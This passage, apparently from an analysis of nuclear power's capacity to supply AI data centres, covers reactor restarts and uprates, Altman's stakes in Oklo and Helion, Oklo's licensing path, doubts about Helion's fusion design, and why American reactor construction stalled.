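According to the Associated Press, no commercial reactor is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began to decommission it. Palisades will probably be the first. The 805 MW reactor closed in May 2022, and Holtec International bought it to dismantle it. Michigan officials encouraged Holtec to reopen it instead and contributed state money, because they wanted to keep the jobs and the power. The DOE approved a $1.5 billion loan in 2024. In July 2025 the NRC granted Palisades the kind of exemption that Constellation is now seeking.

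Holtec began loading fuel into the Palisades reactor at the end of August 2026. *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (Symonds, 2026) reported that the company then hoped to restart early in 2027. On September 21 Holtec announced that it had stopped loading because a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) had tilted after the loading machine released it. *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reported in mid-October that the NRC would let Holtec retrieve the assembly. Engineers designed and built a machine for the job in two weeks, and they had removed the assembly by October 26.

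By November 30 all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor vessel was closed, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, and bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which it sustains its chain reaction. It can connect the generator to the grid and raise power only after those steps.

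Holtec took three months to load fuel and close the reactor vessel, including a delay of about five weeks caused by one fuel assembly. Constellation can't load fuel until the NRC approves its package. If approval comes in the spring, a similar mishap would probably delay the restart past mid-2027, but the plant could still restart later that year.

Duane Arnold is the smallest of the three, at about 610 MW. It was due to close in October 2020, but a derecho (a long-lived windstorm) damaged it that August, and its owner, NextEra Energy, left it shut. NextEra now plans to restart it. Its chief executive, John Ketchum, said that after looking at the plant's condition the company "felt really good about the ability to bring it back".

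### Are the restarts safe?

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the public money behind the restarts should go toward reducing safety risks. Utilities built most American reactors between 1970 and 1990, to designs based on the natural disasters known at the time, but climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman accepts that owners could restore the plants if they set a high enough safety standard and paid to meet it, but he told the Associated Press that this is "not happening at this point."

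The owners disagree, though mostly in general terms. Dominguez has said Constellation sped up its restart "without compromising quality or safety", and Holtec says safety remains its focus. The NRC has set up a panel to oversee the Pennsylvania restart and says it will inspect new and restored components and check that the plant can operate safely. At a public meeting in July 2026, where some residents recalled the 1979 accident, NRC and FEMA officials described the emergency plans they are reviewing for the surrounding counties.

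None of this deals directly with Lyman's point about the weather, and the storm at Duane Arnold shows that the risk is real. The relicensing route is largely designed to return a plant to the requirements it met before it closed. Constellation must also restore the FLEX program, which provides portable pumps and generators for disasters worse than the original design allowed for. That partly answers Lyman, but it helps a plant cope with damage rather than prevent it.

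### How much power restarts and upgrades can add

Set against Epoch AI's estimate of 6 GW for a single training run in 2030, these projects are useful but small:

| Project | Added capacity | Share of 6 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 | 835 MW | 14% |
| Palisades | 805 MW | 13% |
| Duane Arnold | about 610 MW | 10% |
| All three restarts | 2,250 MW | 38% |
| Upgrades under the Constellation–Google deal | 890 MW | 15% |

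Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to add 21 GW of demand in 2026. The three restarts together would cover less than six weeks of that growth.

Few other closed reactors are likely to restart. A restart is cheap only if the plant's expensive parts are still intact, as they were at Three Mile Island. Of the thirteen American reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022, three are being revived, and dismantling has begun at the other ten.

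Upgrades to running reactors, called uprates, can add about as much power as the Unit 1 restart. Better turbines and other equipment let a reactor produce more power, and the NRC must approve any increase in its licensed output. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the cost of the Google deal at $4.3 billion for 890 MW. That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, two and a half times the cost per kilowatt of restarting Unit 1. A further agreement with Amazon brings the total to about 1,080 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026).

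In March 2026 the DOE set a goal of 5 GW of additional nuclear capacity by 2029 from restarts, uprates and longer operating lives. The three restarts and Constellation's upgrades would supply about two-thirds of that. In October the department offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for upgrades at eight plants, but the company has not yet made a final decision to proceed at all eight.

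## New reactors: Sam Altman's stakes in Oklo and Helion

Owners can restart or upgrade a limited number of old reactors, so nuclear power can keep growing in the United States only if companies build new ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed two companies that hope to build them. Oklo is developing small fission reactors, which split heavy atoms as existing nuclear plants do. Helion is working on fusion, which joins light atoms and has never supplied electricity commercially.

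Epoch AI judged that new reactor designs would come too late to matter by 2030, but Oklo and Helion are still useful to compare. The NRC once refused Oklo a license, while Helion already has the licenses it needs to start building its generator. If regulation is the main obstacle to new nuclear power, Helion should have the easier path.

### What Altman owns

Altman began backing Oklo and Helion in 2015 and has chaired both boards. "I'm all-in on energy," he told CNBC in 2023, and Malay Mail (2023) reported that he linked his nuclear investment to the huge amounts of power AI would need. In Oklo's announcement of his departure in April 2025, he said that energy and computing limits had been "fundamental constraints on technological progress". This is close to the first half of the argument that the nuclear stall limits AI, though Altman has a financial interest in the answer.

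Altman stepped down as Oklo's chair to avoid a conflict of interest before OpenAI and Oklo discussed a supply agreement, according to *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* (Dalton, 2025). His current stake in Oklo is not public. His last disclosed stake was 6.65 million shares, or 4.8% of the company, in March 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy, a site that compiles securities filings. Oklo's *Proxy Statement* (2026) does not list him among holders of more than 5%, and the company no longer has to list a smaller stake because he has left the board. If he kept all 6.65 million shares, he owned about 3.8% of Oklo in April 2026.

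His stake in Helion is much larger. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, GeekWire reported. That stake was valued at roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, when Helion was worth $5.4 billion. In June, investors valued the company at $15.5 billion, according to *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* (Proctor, 2026). At that price, Altman's stake would be worth about $4.6 billion on paper, assuming he neither bought nor sold shares.

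OpenAI is also a potential customer of Helion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), Altman says he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies reached an agreement in 2024, and Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as they explored a larger agreement. OpenAI has not yet received any power from Helion.

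Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024. When asked what this meant in practice, he said the recusal covered the decision to go ahead and the final approval of terms. By that description, he could still propose and recommend the partnership, which he did. A large OpenAI contract could raise the value of his Helion shares long before the company delivers any electricity, so he has a conflict of interest whether or not the technology works.

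The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May about OpenAI's handling of such conflicts. It noted that OpenAI's board had set up a committee to review them but had disclosed no details. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into the matter. Altman has rejected Musk's accusations of self-dealing.

### Oklo's refused license and the DOE route

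In March 2020 Oklo asked the NRC to license a 1.5 MW reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. The agency refused in January 2022, saying that Oklo had left significant gaps in its description of possible accidents and its classification of safety-related systems and components. It had not found the reactor unsafe, and it left Oklo free to apply again.

The refusal is weak evidence of excessive regulation, because accident analysis is central to any safety review. Aurora was also very different from the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC had written most of its rules, so Oklo had more to explain than a conventional applicant. But other startups with unconventional designs satisfied the NRC. In December 2023 it allowed Kairos Power to build a test reactor, about two years after the company applied.

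Oklo has since turned to the DOE, which can authorize some reactors itself without an NRC license. An executive order of May 2025 led the department to set up a Reactor Pilot Program, which aimed to bring at least three test reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. Four met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026). Patel's *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026) reports that Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas became the fifth to reach criticality in August, and the first on private land.

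Five reactors in about 14 months is a fast pace for an industry known for delay. But Oklo does not sell electricity from Groves, a low-power test reactor meant to give the company experience for a separate business making radioactive isotopes for medicine, industry and research. A company can reach criticality at very low power without solving the harder problem of running a plant at full output for years.

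NPR reported in January 2026 that the DOE had also rewritten its internal safety and security rules for these reactors without public notice, cutting more than 750 pages. Supporters see this as removing needless paperwork, but it makes the program a poor test of how fast a reactor could pass the older standards. Oklo also has unusual ties to the department. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on its board until February 2025, and E&E News' *Nuclear startup rides a wave of AI hype and the Trump presidency* calls its political pedigree "nearly unmatched for the Trump era". Influence can't fully explain Oklo's progress, since four other companies reached criticality first.

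Aurora is the plant that is meant to sell power. Oklo now plans a 75 MW version and broke ground in September 2025. In June 2026 the DOE approved its preliminary safety analysis, which covers the plant's hazards, possible accidents and safety controls, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). Oklo still needs three things:

- **Fuel.** The DOE has granted Oklo uranium recovered from an experimental reactor that ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. The facility that will turn it into fuel assemblies was still under construction in April, according to Oklo (2026). Later plants will need another source, and few companies produce uranium enriched to the level Aurora uses.
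- **A finished plant.** Oklo must complete construction, obtain approval of a final safety analysis and pass a readiness review before it can start the reactor.
- **Permission for commercial operation.** Oklo is still seeking an NRC license for this. The DOE route lets it build and gain experience first, so it has postponed the NRC's review more than escaped it.

The opening date has slipped. In 2023 Oklo expected the plant to be active by 2026 or 2027, according to Fortune (2023), and its chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, said that "building one [plant] is relatively easy". By April 2025 the company planned to have its first reactor running before the end of the decade, according to NBC Miami's *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair*.

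Even if Aurora opens on time, 75 MW is only about 1% of the 6 GW that Epoch AI estimated for a single large training run. Oklo plans to build many copies. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Meta to support a 1.2 GW site in Ohio, which would take 16 reactors of Aurora's size. Building many small reactors in factories might lower their cost, but nobody has shown this yet. Ray Rothrock, a venture capitalist who has long invested in nuclear companies, expects small reactors to serve narrower markets such as heavy industry. "They're not going to be the mainstream," he said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

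### Helion has its licenses but no working power plant

Fusion avoids most of this licensing process. It involves no chain reaction that could run out of control, and it leaves no spent uranium fuel. The NRC therefore regulates fusion machines much like particle accelerators, an approach Congress endorsed in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. States can issue the licenses, and by mid-June 2026 Washington State had granted Helion two, one for radioactive materials and one for radioactive emissions to the air. Paleja (2026) reported in *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant* that these licenses allowed Helion to start constructing the generator building for its first plant, Orion.

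Whether Orion will work is much less certain. Most proposed fusion plants would boil water and drive a turbine, like a conventional power station. Helion wants to draw electricity directly from the hot fuel in rapid pulses:

1. Electric coils heat deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) and helium-3 into two rings of plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms.
2. Magnetic fields fire the rings at each other from opposite ends of the machine, and they merge in the middle.
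3. A stronger magnetic field squeezes the merged plasma until some of its atoms fuse.
4. The energy released makes the plasma expand and push back against the field. This drives a current through the coils, which recharges the machine for its next pulse and, if fusion has added enough energy, leaves some to sell.

Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, has reached 150 million °C, three-quarters of the 200 million the company is aiming for in a power plant. The plasma must also be dense enough, and hold its heat long enough, for fusion to produce more energy than the machine loses. Helion has not shown that Polaris can generate net electricity, meaning more electricity than it consumes.

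How much energy fusion must contribute for the machine to break even depends on how efficiently the coils recover electricity. If each pulse uses 100 units and the machine recovers 95, fusion must contribute 5, but if it recovers 80, fusion must contribute 20. Helion says its design recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

Two physicists published papers in 2026 that cast doubt on Helion's approach. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Timothée Nicolas found a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Nicolas thinks Helion's assumptions are "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits he is pessimistic about fusion companies in general. Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's atomic nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons. This matters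 because hot electrons radiate energy away. Helion replies that each pulse ends before the nuclei can cool. Measurements from Polaris could settle much of the dispute, but Helion shares less of its research than its competitors do.

Helion's public goals have become more modest. It first said that Polaris could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It now aims to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more power than it produced. The company says it dropped "net electricity" because the term was poorly defined, although it is common in the industry.

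Helion has also softened its promise to Microsoft. It agreed in 2023 to supply the company from a plant of at least 50 MW, starting in 2028. In September 2026 Neuhauser reported that Helion had removed a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028, and now says only that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, said that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 MW in 2028, and Helion does not expect full power before 2029 or 2030. The later date for full power is less of a retreat than it sounds, because Helion had always allowed for a ramp-up period. The vaguer wording about 2028 is more worrying, since a plant could connect to the grid and "operate" without supplying any electricity. Investors still added $35 million to Helion's June funding round a week after Neuhauser's report, according to Stiffler (2026),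 in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*.

The talks with OpenAI reportedly involved 5 GW by 2030, which equals 100 plants of 50 MW. If Orion reached full power at the start of 2029, Helion would have to open about one more plant a week until the end of 2030 to complete the other 99. Larger plants would reduce the number needed, but Helion has not yet shown that the first one will work.

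### Why the United States stopped building reactors

Helion's case shows that light regulation isn't enough when the technology is unproven. Ordinary fission reactors have worked for decades, so unproven technology can't explain why they have stalled.

President Trump's May 2025 order on NRC reform blames the regulator for the stall in nuclear power. According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorized since then had entered commercial operation. The order requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. It also requires the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Critics argue that this assumption gives regulators no natural point at which to stop asking for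 more protection.

Reform was already under way. The ADVANCE Act cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews, and the agency has drawn up a new licensing framework, Part 53, for reactors of any design. Reviews have become faster too. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, plans to build in Wyoming. The evaluation took 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled.

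The count in the executive order is misleading, however, because the NRC can't approve reactors that nobody proposes. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, and none applied to build a new one for nearly three decades after 1978. After applications resumed, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Companies completed two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners of two more, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and construction never began on the other ten. Gas was cheap by then, as it was when the owner of Three Mile Island Unit 1 closed that reactor.

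Vogtle's owners went ahead with two new reactors, which the NRC licensed in February 2012. The owners expected to finish them in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion, but finished in 2023 and 2024 for more than $35 billion. The project took about 14 years, including early site work. With financing, the reactors cost about $16,000 per kilowatt, roughly eight times what Constellation is paying per kilowatt to restart Unit 1.

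Most of the delay came after regulators issued the license. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had not finished the detailed engineering when construction began. A factory in Louisiana delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects, crews had to redo wiring, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation also contributed, because a 2009 rule that new reactors must withstand the impact of a large aircraft forced Westinghouse to redesign the building around the reactor. But that redesign can't account for most of a seven-year delay and $21 billion in extra cost.

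Research on older plants points to several causes. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, and rose further for plants still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident brought new safety requirements. In South Korea, where companies built standard designs repeatedly, costs fell. South Korea's experience shows that nuclear plants don't have to become more expensive, but the comparison can't separate the effect of its regulation from that of its steady construction program.

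The study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if a company built the plant in a single night. Leaving out interest matters a great deal for a project like Vogtle, because interest builds up with every year of delay. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the study's choices masked the real cost of construction, and that early demonstration reactors distorted the data.

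Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in American plant costs between 1976 and 1987. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, the reverse of what usually happens in manufacturing. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase.

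Soft costs and regulation overlap, though. Brian Potter, who writes about the economics of construction, argued in 2022 that regulation caused many of these costs. When the rules changed during construction, engineers had to redesign parts of the plant and crews had to redo finished work. Strict quality checks also required more paperwork, more supervisors and more waiting. A study that records a supervisor's salary as a management cost can therefore understate the role of regulation.

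This makes regulation a plausible cause of much of the damage in the 1970s and 1980s. It is a weaker explanation for the years since 2012, when companies had permission to build 14 reactors and mostly chose not to. NuScale, a small-reactor developer, also won NRC approval for its design, after spending more than $500 million preparing its application, but its first project collapsed in 2023 after the expected price of its power rose by about half. Cheaper licensing would have saved NuScale money, but its customers would still have faced high construction costs.

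Faster licensing also does little to shorten construction. If a developer applied in December 2026 and the NRC met its new 18-month deadline, the decision would come by mid-2028. If construction then took six to eight years, the worldwide average, the reactor would open between 2034 and 2036. A gas plant started at the same time could be running by about the end of 2030, even with today's long waits for turbines.
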